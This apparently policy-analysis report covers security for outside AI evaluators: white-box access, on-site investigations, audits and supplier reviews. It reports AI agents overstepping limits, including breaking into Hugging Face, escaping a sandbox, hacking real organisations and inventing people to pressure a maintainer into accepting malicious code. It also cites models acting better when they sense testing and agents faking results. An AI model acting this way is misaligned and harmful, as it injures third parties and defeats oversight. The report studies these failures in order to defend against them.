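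A researcher's nationality can affect access even when the work is not classified. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If the rules covered a lab's training methods, the lab might need a licence before explaining them to an outside researcher who was a Chinese citizen, even if her organisation held a security certificate.

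Whether export rules cover a particular model depends on the controls in force at the time. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind it. The twelve-person group should therefore ask the lab early about nationality limits. The group should not try to avoid those limits by hiring only American citizens, because American employers who do so without a legal requirement can break anti-discrimination law.

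### Why evaluators want the internals

Evaluators could avoid much of this trouble by only querying models. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, argues that this no longer works well for tests of deception. Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, and some then behave better. A model that deceives its developers could therefore look harmless in the test and act differently afterwards.

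Apollo's best evidence comes from a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3 and measured how often it acted covertly. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators who could only send prompts and read answers could not have run this experiment.

A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic studied the internals of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of such unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model wrote it down. The finding suggests that an evaluator limited to text would miss much of this awareness, although the methods for reading a model's internals are uncertain and the model did not necessarily change its behaviour in all those cases.

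Apollo wants evaluators to get access to, at a minimum, the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with weaker safeguards, and activations. It also wants "steerable endpoints", which let an evaluator change a model's internal state while it runs. For example, suppose researchers have found a unit vector *v* in the model's activations that tracks the idea "this is a test". If the activations at some layer are *h*, they can replace *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, which removes only the component along *v*. The model then runs as if the idea had not come up. Apollo argues that if a lab's own evaluators use such a method, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the lab can show that they don't need it.

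Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits from better access. But nothing on its list requires a copy of the weights, because a lab can edit reasoning, fine-tune a model and subtract *v* on its own servers. Apollo writes that deep access is compatible with protecting secrets and suggests isolated evaluation environments, but leaves the technical details to future research.

### Working on the lab's systems

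In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, one lab explained that it already gave third parties access to its most capable models through an interface so that it could keep control of the weights and source code. How much such an interface can offer beyond text is an open question.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly without copying its parameters. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already offers something similar for models with public weights. A researcher sends a small program, and the project's servers run it inside the model and return the results.

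The twelve-person group could have a much smaller security problem if the lab processed the activations on its own servers. The imaginary model in the earlier example produced 2 terabytes of activations per million tokens. If the group only needs a score for how strongly each token suggests deception, the lab can return 2 megabytes of scores instead. The group's rented cloud storage would then hold nothing that revealed the architecture.

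Interfaces can also leak information about a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that the probabilities a model returns can reveal its internal size. To score every possible next token, a model multiplies its final list of activations by a fixed table of numbers. If that list has 10,000 entries, the scores can vary in only 10,000 independent directions, even if the model chooses among 100,000 tokens. An outsider who collects somewhat more than 10,000 complete sets of scores can count these directions and so learn the length of the list.

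An interface that lets people both set and read activations needs even more care. If a layer only multiplies its 10,000 inputs by a table of weights, a dishonest evaluator can set one input to 1 and the rest to 0, and the output will be one column of the table. After 10,000 such requests, they have the whole table, about 200 megabytes. Real layers are more complicated, but the lab would still need to limit how much data comes out, restrict which operations people can run, and monitor requests for strange patterns.

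A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted even from the machine's owner and can produce a signed proof of which program it is running. The lab loads the model, the evaluator loads its tests, and the enclave outputs only results that both have agreed on, so the lab doesn't see the test questions and the evaluator doesn't see the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that these tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. An enclave also can't prevent the agreed results from revealing too much.

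The simplest arrangement is to bring the researchers to the lab. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". In 2026, labs showed that it was feasible, at least for a handful of people. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries handle such visits, with document review rooms, records of who opened which file, and a ban on wireless connections from outsiders' devices. They conclude that labs can probably manage the security risks this way. They base this mostly on the comparison with other industries, since they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried the deepest level of access on a closed model.

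| Arrangement | What the outsider holds | What the lab still needs to know about the outsider | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | The whole model | Whether it could resist attackers who would otherwise target the lab | Very few groups could |
| Interface to internals | A key and the agreed results | Whether its accounts, laptops and staff are secure | The lab chooses the available operations |
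| Secure enclave | The agreed results | Whether the test program is safe to run | Slow and hard to set up |
| Lab's laptops and offices | Its memory and whatever the lab lets out | Whether its staff are trustworthy and free of conflicts | The lab controls the workplace |

Hosting also takes work from the lab's staff, who have to prepare the machines, answer questions and check any material that leaves. Charnock and colleagues warn that labs may lack staff with the time or experience to do this, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. A lab may well find it easier to host one group of six for months than ten groups of two, which would favour evaluators it already knows.

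Hosting can keep sensitive findings even from the evaluator's own organisation. METR (2026) described an exercise in which one of its researchers looked for ways to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic received the full 26-page report. Within METR, only some staff received a copy, and it was redacted. The security of METR's own servers matters much less for such work, because the most sensitive findings never need to be stored on them.

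### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case of on-site access followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was contracted by METR, investigate the agents' behaviour.

METR (2026) reports that OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It later invited them back twice, partly to clear up questions about how it had put the data together, for a total of six days. The investigators received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw reasoning, could talk to staff, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credit. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*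 that they took no payment.

The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the damage went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The period in scope was 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. That period included the peak of the attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the activity leading up to it began in May. Greenblatt adds that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

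The investigators also could not query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. There is a security reason to disable a model that has just broken into another company, but it meant that the investigators, who could read what the model had done, could not test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

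OpenAI could ask for redactions. In beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the post points out. Readers can't verify this, but METR would damage its reputation if the statement turned out to be false.

Because the visits were short and there was so much material, the investigators also had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. With more time on site, people could have read more of the transcripts, though no small team could have read everything.

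### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same pledge on 12 September. The two labs have since interpreted the promise very differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the lab chose this form of access so that evaluators could study information it won't publish and report their conclusions. Anthropic withholds this information because it could help malicious people or competitors. The six METR staff use Anthropic's hardware, so the lab can manage their machines the way it manages its employees' machines.

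Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At the lowest level, SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Evaluators with more access to secrets thus also have more freedom to publish, which seems backwards for security unless Anthropic gives the most access to those it trusts most and doesn't rely on control over publication to keep its secrets.

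Anthropic keeps some control over what METR publishes. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in limited areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of the architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information it had to leave out and whether it agrees with the redactions.

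Under the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November, outsiders can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more access than a key to query a model provides. But each organisation's work is narrow. METR, for example, will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and a second assessment still depends on agreement about its scope.

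Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can withhold material because of security risks, technical difficulties or intellectual property, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Outsiders can't read employees' Slack messages.

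Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but it is unrelated to the attestation in an accountant's SOC 2 report. Zvi adds that OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce is under a tighter restriction and can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

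Both labs' published conditions cover devices, workplaces, people and publication, though the labs may also have privately asked for certificates or audit reports.

### Independence in somebody else's office

One objection is that evaluators can't be very independent if the lab owns their laptops, chooses their contacts and can end their visit. If the lab manages the laptops, it may also be able to see which files the evaluators open and what they write in early drafts. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that nobody should call the Hugging Face report independent, because OpenAI could redact it, stop providing free computing credit or leave METR out of the next investigation. The commenter praised the investigators but criticised the terms they worked under.

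Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report, made a similar complaint about the November programme. According to Zvi, they see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge and think it makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more careful about talking to outsiders, even approved ones.

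OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Another commenter on the Hugging Face report defended the arrangements, pointing out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first access proved insufficient. A third thought the result was much better than having only the company's account.

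Both sides are partly right, but they often treat all restrictions alike. Some restrictions limit what information leaves the lab, such as a requirement to use a company laptop or a ban on publishing details of the architecture. These protect the lab's secrets and do little harm to the evaluation, provided that evaluators can tell readers what they had to leave out. Other restrictions limit what evaluators can find out, such as a list of employees they may speak to or a cut-off date for transcripts. These can prevent a team from discovering a problem. They have some security value because, as RAND points out, a conversation can reveal a valuable method. But a lab that has already vetted six people and given them source code gains fairly little security by keeping them away from an engineer who wants to report a concern.

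By this test, Anthropic's terms for METR are better than OpenAI's for Apollo, because Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. But METR still depends on the lab. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but those examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR's team is also small by comparison. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns a security testing company, was delighted by the news and hopes that other labs will follow.

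METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A lab could provide all of this access on its own premises without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

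## Security failures at evaluators in 2026 and what certificates do not test

In August 2026 three of the best-known evaluators reported security failures: METR, Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most capable models. Attackers had stolen a key from METR and probed its systems. At AISI and Irregular, models under test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The usual certificates and audit reports mainly cover theft and break-ins, and hardly cover what a model under test can reach.

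### METR's two near-misses

In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal rented server and put it on the public internet behind a login page. METR reports that the app, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login, leaving the server open for several days. An attacker took a key that METR used to access publicly available models and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

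METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner. Its evaluations often use enormous amounts of computing and produce strange errors, so neither looked unusual. Its dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the developer's system had rejected for exceeding a limit. And because METR wasn't paying, it had no bill to worry about, and it couldn't cap spending on the key. Free credits are common in this field, so other evaluators may have the same problem.

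In early May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems, tried to log in and sent staff fake messages. Around the same time, METR's public website for reading transcripts had a bug that could expose unpublished results. The database behind the site also held some material from sensitive models, which METR had included by accident. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

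METR called both incidents near-misses because the consequences were limited and, as far as it knows, nobody reached sensitive information. Its precautions helped in March, because METR keeps the keys for unreleased models separate from the keys for public ones and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. In May that separation had failed, and the outcome depended more on luck.

METR has since tightened its rules on putting its keys or data on machines it doesn't own, and it reviews any app that a researcher wants to make public. It has moved its public services to an environment separate from its internal systems, added spending alerts to keys where it can, made its credentials expire sooner, and hired a security lead. METR described these measures, as they stood on 30 July, in a post. It also wrote there that a first scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties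 during its own evaluations, and promised a more detailed update.

METR already had its SOC 2 Type 1 report when these incidents happened, but they don't show that the report was wrong. The accountant had judged only the design of the controls, seven months before the theft, and the researcher's personal server was almost certainly outside the report's scope. The May incident is harder to classify because METR doesn't say whether the public website was part of the platform the accountant examined.

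A Type 2 report might not have prevented either incident. The accountant picks samples from lists that the organisation supplies, and a server that the security staff don't know about isn't on those lists. For the public website, the accountant would probably have looked for a record that somebody had tested and approved the software, but wouldn't normally have searched the code for bugs. A penetration test would have been more likely to find the website's bug.

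A lab can reasonably infer that an evaluator with sensible written controls can still lose a key, and that it should limit what each key can do. METR's failures don't show that it is less secure than evaluators without a SOC 2 report, because METR looked for its failures and published them, while others may have had worse ones that they never noticed or never disclosed.

### AISI's tests with the internet switched on

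AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

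AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting outside their limits for up to three days. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught them. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran.

The agents used a connection that AISI had deliberately given them. None broke out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment that separates a test from other systems. AISI had judged the risk of this connection acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the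 agent's limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. The institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

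### Irregular's open connection

At Irregular, the internet connection was a mistake. The company runs thousands of simulations on a model before release, often within 48 to 72 hours. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers overlooked a little-known real website with the same name as their fictional target, and that a few models took the site for part of the exercise. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular has no evidence that anyone breached customer systems or leaked customer data.

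Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run dated from April. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the host removed it about an hour later. A wider search found a fourth incident, again in a test built by Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

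Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. It attributes the error to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and accepts that either side could have caught it by checking the connection beforehand or watching the logs. The failure was therefore partly in what the two organisations had agreed, and an auditor who examined only Irregular might have missed it.

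The two companies also describe the extent of the problem differently. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to a single test scenario, while Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. They may be counting differently, since one faulty setting could affect several scenarios. But an outside reader can't tell how many of Irregular's tests had an open connection, or for how long.

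### What the labs now ask for

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found the first suspicious transcripts. By 31 August it had resumed the external ones under new conditions. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the lab reports that it has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

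- By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model itself. The evaluator keeps the keys outside the sandbox and verifies the setup before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision and without internet access. The evaluator also confirms that the task is solvable.
- Every prompt states which targets, actions and networks are in scope. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim that there is no internet may be false.
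- A live monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

This is the closest any lab has come to publishing security requirements for outside evaluators. Anthropic doesn't mention a certificate or say whether anyone checks that evaluators keep their commitment. The practices apply in full only to evaluators that run hacking tests with their own tools. They wouldn't apply to the twelve-person group from the earlier example if it only asked an unreleased model questions about its reasoning.

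OpenAI announced its own review on 4 August. It planned to examine how it identifies riskier evaluations, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also planned to set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test, and to clarify how incidents should be reported. OpenAI promised to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other labs within weeks.

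By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the review or the meetings had produced requirements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says some labs have published principles for third-party assessments, but links these to the September pledges to embed evaluators, not to OpenAI's August review. Irregular's promised white paper on running hacking tests safely doesn't seem to have appeared either. OpenAI may have changed its contracts privately, and evaluators might not be free to discuss that.

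Governments have moved faster, though only with voluntary guidance. On 16 October three American agencies, including NIST, published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network connections, tests of the safeguards before use, and a policy for shutting agents down. They also recommend independent audits of controls and monitoring, but there is no certificate for passing such an audit. Australia's cybersecurity authorities have published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

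In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards. The government also wants to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. It is not yet clear whether the amendment would apply to a small evaluator.

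### OpenAI's list compared with the certificates

OpenAI's list is a useful test of the existing certificates because OpenAI wrote it in response to real failures. The next table gives a judgement of what each audit would normally examine. "If added" means the auditor would examine the item only if the organisation had written its own control for it.

| OpenAI's item | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 | Cyber Essentials Plus |
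|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying higher-risk evaluations | Checks that the organisation assesses its risks, not whether it rates each AI test correctly | Much the same, with more attention to the method | No |
| Agreeing on scope with the lab | If added | If added | No |
| Requests for internet access or lowered safeguards | If added; may check that someone approved a change | If added; may check that someone approved a change | No |
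| Isolation | Network barriers around the audited system, mainly against intruders | Separation of networks and test systems, usually by sample | Incoming connections, not what a test machine can reach |
| Credentials | Yes, on systems in scope | Yes, on systems in scope | Partly: user accounts and the second login step |
| Monitoring | Yes, for intruders and faults; for a model's actions, if added | Yes, for intruders and faults; for a model's actions, if added | No |
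| Stop conditions | If added | If added | No |
| Incident notice and escalation | Yes, against the organisation's own plan | Yes, against the organisation's own plan | No |

The certificates cover credentials best, which an auditor of almost any company would check. But an auditor would probably never have seen the machine that held METR's stolen key.

Auditors also check incident reporting for these certificates, but mostly against an organisation's own deadlines. AISI detected its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. Irregular told OpenAI about its problem on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. An auditor could count both delays as failures if a contract required notice within 24 hours, but would have little to measure them against without a deadline.

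The audits mostly check whether outsiders can get in, which is what a normal company worries about, whereas a hacking test needs isolation that stops the model getting out. Cyber Essentials requires firewalls that block unwanted incoming connections and lets ordinary computers connect outwards. A Cyber Essentials Plus assessor could therefore scan every laptop at an evaluator and find nothing wrong without ever asking whether the test machines could reach the internet. AISI's incident report does recommend Cyber Essentials, but as protection for the organisations that a misbehaving agent might attack.

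Ordinary monitoring has a similar weakness. Irregular points out that logs from a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so existing tools flag much of what the model is supposed to do. An evaluator's intrusion detection system could satisfy a SOC 2 auditor and still miss a model moving from a fictional target to a real one.

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are also mainly about protecting an organisation's information and services. Neither AISI nor Irregular reported losing a lab's secrets. The people at risk were strangers, such as the maintainer of the software project. An auditor who checked only whether the evaluator had protected its customers' data might have found no problem.

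A control written specifically for AI tests would have helped Irregular. For example, a rule could have required an engineer to try to reach the internet from each test machine before every evaluation and save the result. An accountant doing a Type 2 examination could then have picked 25 evaluations and checked that each had a saved result. This rule would have helped AISI much less, because AISI allowed internet access intentionally and an auditor would have accepted it as an approved setting. AISI's mistake was to rely on an old judgement about how models behave, which most accountants aren't qualified to question.

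### What an evaluator-specific audit would add

An audit designed for evaluators that run AI agents would have to test the environment itself, because reading a sample of transcripts is not enough to catch rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1 run out of 10,000, an auditor who reads 25 transcripts has about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing it, and would need to read around 30,000 for a 95% chance. But if an internet connection is open in every run, the auditor can find it in a minute by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine.

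The auditor should also set off the alarm deliberately, for example by having a harmless script contact a forbidden address that the auditor controls, and time how long the evaluator takes to stop the run. Timing should start at the forbidden action, not at the alert. By that measure, AISI's response took up to three days, not one hour. After the incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of NCSC, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight.

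An auditor could also check whether the evaluator and the lab agree on the terms of a test by comparing their written descriptions of it. If anyone had done this for Anthropic and Irregular, they might have found that one description ruled out internet access while the other allowed it. The comparison would also show who can approve internet access or the removal of a safeguard, and whether anyone reconsiders old approvals when a more capable model arrives. New models can arrive between yearly audits, so the evaluator would need a rule that each one triggers a new review.

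Evaluators also need detailed records, because they often discover these problems months later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that finds a faulty setting can tell each customer which of that customer's tests were affected. The evaluator can do this only if it has saved the exact configuration of every run. An auditor could pick an old run at random and ask for its network settings, its software version and the name of the person who approved the run.

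To check keys, the auditor would have to look beyond the official list of systems. They could compare the lab's record of where each key has been used with the evaluator's list of approved machines, and check that each key has a spending limit or at least an alert. In March, that comparison might have exposed the theft from METR within days, though it would have needed the lab's help.

Existing security firms could carry out most of these tests if they also understood AI agents. METR already pays one, Calif, to attack its systems and investigate its incidents. But there is no agreed standard for the tests, so one lab might accept a firm's report and another might ignore it. A firm could also miss flaws that nobody knows about yet. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own sandbox through such a flaw, and a check of the settings would not have revealed it, though live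 monitoring might still have stopped them.

Such an audit could also make tests less realistic or slower. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and that a company with 48 hours to test a model can't spend 24 of them on checks. Evaluators would have to automate most of the checks and leave people only the difficult decisions, such as whether to allow internet access.

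Many outside organisations wouldn't need all of this. If the twelve-person group only sends questions to a model and reads the answers, the model has no tools to attack anyone with, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report with a suitable scope may be enough. If the group later gives the model a computer to work on, the old report would still be accurate but wouldn't cover the most dangerous part of the group's work.

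## A lab's own security review, and whether labs would help with it

Even if the twelve-person group has a good SOC 2 report, a lab still has to decide whether the group is secure enough for a particular model and kind of access. Large companies regularly make similar decisions about suppliers. Labs have not published their security reviews of evaluators, so the nearest evidence is what OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft ask of suppliers and other business partners.

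Anthropic does not appear to have published security terms for its suppliers. Its *Independent Contractor Agreement* lets consultants use confidential information only to provide their services, and OpenAI's outside testers make a similar promise.

### How a review proceeds

The company first works out how sensitive the material is and where the outsider will handle it. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) separates confidential data from highly confidential data, which includes information about the development or testing of Microsoft's products. Under a similar rule, an unreleased model's answers would almost certainly be highly confidential. A supplier that keeps highly confidential data on its own systems must provide independent proof of its security. But if its staff work entirely inside Microsoft's or a customer's network, Microsoft only asks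 the supplier to assess itself every year. If they sometimes work outside that network, Microsoft treats the work as taking place at the supplier.

The outsider then answers a questionnaire. Google has two: the vendor fills in one about itself as a whole, and the Google employee in charge of the project is mainly responsible for one about the project. Google's questions are broader than a SOC 2 examination and cover parts of the vendor unrelated to the project, because a weakness there could still cause a leak. A question about servers that staff rent for themselves might have led METR to the machine that held its stolen key, if whoever answered it had asked the researchers.

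A company can also ask for evidence, as Meta does in its yearly assessment of app developers who handle its users' data. For many questions, Meta's *Data Security Requirements* asks for a written policy and proof that the developer follows it, usually a screenshot. To show that its laptops are encrypted, a developer must send a screenshot of the setting that applies to all of them, since one encrypted laptop proves little about the others.

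Google may then ask for the results of the vendor's latest penetration test, which must cover all the infrastructure that the project uses. If Google considers the project high-risk, its own security team may test the systems as well.

Google also reviews the design of any planned connection between its systems and the vendor's, mostly without involving the vendor. A lab would need to talk to an evaluator at this point to find out which machines can use the key, where the model's answers go, and what the model can reach if it acts as an agent. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about that last point.

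The review usually produces a list of things to fix. Google sorts problems into four grades by severity. Vendors must fix critical problems, or put other safeguards in place, before Google shares any data. They normally have 90 days from the start of the work to fix high-severity ones. Google encourages them to fix medium ones and may insist on it before renewing a contract. The lowest grade is for information only. Vendors can reply that they won't fix something, or propose a different safeguard for a Google engineer to assess.

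Suppose the lab finds that the twelve-person group keeps its key in a document that anyone with the link can open, that two of its laptops are unencrypted, and that it has no written plan for incidents. On Google's scale, these problems might be rated critical, high and medium, respectively. The group could move the key in an afternoon. But a 90-day deadline for encrypting the laptops would be useless if the group's evaluation lasts three weeks. The lab would have to ask for encryption before the evaluation starts or knowingly accept the risk.

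### Contract, accounts and repeat reviews

The contract normally sets a deadline for the outsider to report a security incident. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) gives suppliers 48 hours. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) gives subcontractors that provide services to OpenAI or on its behalf 24 hours. Google's *Information Protection Addendum*, in the version that took effect in July 2024, allows 72 hours.

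These deadlines would not necessarily have helped in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's 2025 terms define a security incident as unauthorised access to OpenAI's data, or damage to it, and Google's definition is similar. If a model under test broke into a third party's website without affecting the lab's data, the 48-hour deadline would not apply. A lab that wants to hear about such break-ins has to add them to the definition.

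The contract also covers what happens to the data afterwards. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI chooses whether the supplier deletes or returns its data. Under the 2026 terms, subcontractors must keep confidential data for seven years unless the contract or the data-handling plan sets a different period. Seven years may make sense for business records but would be strange for transcripts of an unreleased model, so an evaluator should check that its contract sets a shorter period.

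Under both sets of terms, OpenAI or an auditor it chooses can inspect the outsider's records and premises during the contract and for a year afterwards. OpenAI has to give reasonable notice and look only at what it needs to check compliance.

Then the company sets up accounts, and OpenAI's 2026 terms restrict who gets them. At least 15 days before the work starts, the subcontractor must name everyone who will take part, and it must report any change within 24 hours. It must verify their identities, check their criminal records for the past seven years where the law allows, and check their names against sanctions lists. They may use only devices that their employer manages, unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. If one of them leaves, the subcontractor must close the person's accounts within one business day and tell OpenAI within two hours about any account that OpenAI manages.

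Finally, the company repeats the review. Microsoft's suppliers assess themselves every year, and again if they want to take on a different kind of work. A supplier that misses the 90-day deadline gets a "red" status, and Microsoft's purchasing system then blocks new orders. An evaluator's access can change within a year. The twelve-person group might start with a key in January and ask for activations in April, and its January answers wouldn't cover where it planned to store the activations.

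### Which certificates count

The next table shows what each company accepts. Meta's row is about app developers, so it is weaker evidence than the others.

| Company and outsider | Certificate or report | Whether it replaces the company's own checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, suppliers (2025) | A yearly independent audit, such as SOC 2 Type 2 or ISO 27001 | No; OpenAI can still send questionnaires and inspect |
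| OpenAI, professional services (2026) | Periodic SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 or an equivalent review | No; OpenAI can still send questionnaires and inspect |
| Google, suppliers | No particular one; Google may accept SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several others if less than 12 months old | Sometimes, for its audits of how suppliers protect personal information and for penetration tests |
| Microsoft, suppliers holding highly confidential data that isn't personal | ISO 27001, or an independent assessment against Microsoft's own requirements | ISO 27001 replaces the assessment; SOC 2 may cover its security section; the supplier still assesses itself |
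| Meta, app developers | None required; Meta considers ISO 27001, ISO 27018 (for personal data in the cloud) and SOC 2 Type 2 | No; Meta still asks about specific safeguards |

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are the only certificates or reports that appear in every row, and no company names Cyber Essentials. OpenAI's examples specify SOC 2 Type 2, so OpenAI might not accept a Type 1 report, like the one METR has published, from a supplier. Certificates reduce the work of a review but don't eliminate it. Even Google, which will accept a recent report instead of doing its own audit, wants a responsible officer to certify in writing that nothing important has changed since.

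The companies also check the quality and scope of these documents. Microsoft accepts a SOC 2 report for its security section only if the auditor's opinion has no qualifications. It tells software suppliers not to send a data centre's ISO 27001 certificate when the contract calls for one that covers their own service. Meta says a certificate must be relevant to the computing environment in question. The twelve-person group therefore couldn't just forward its cloud provider's certificate.

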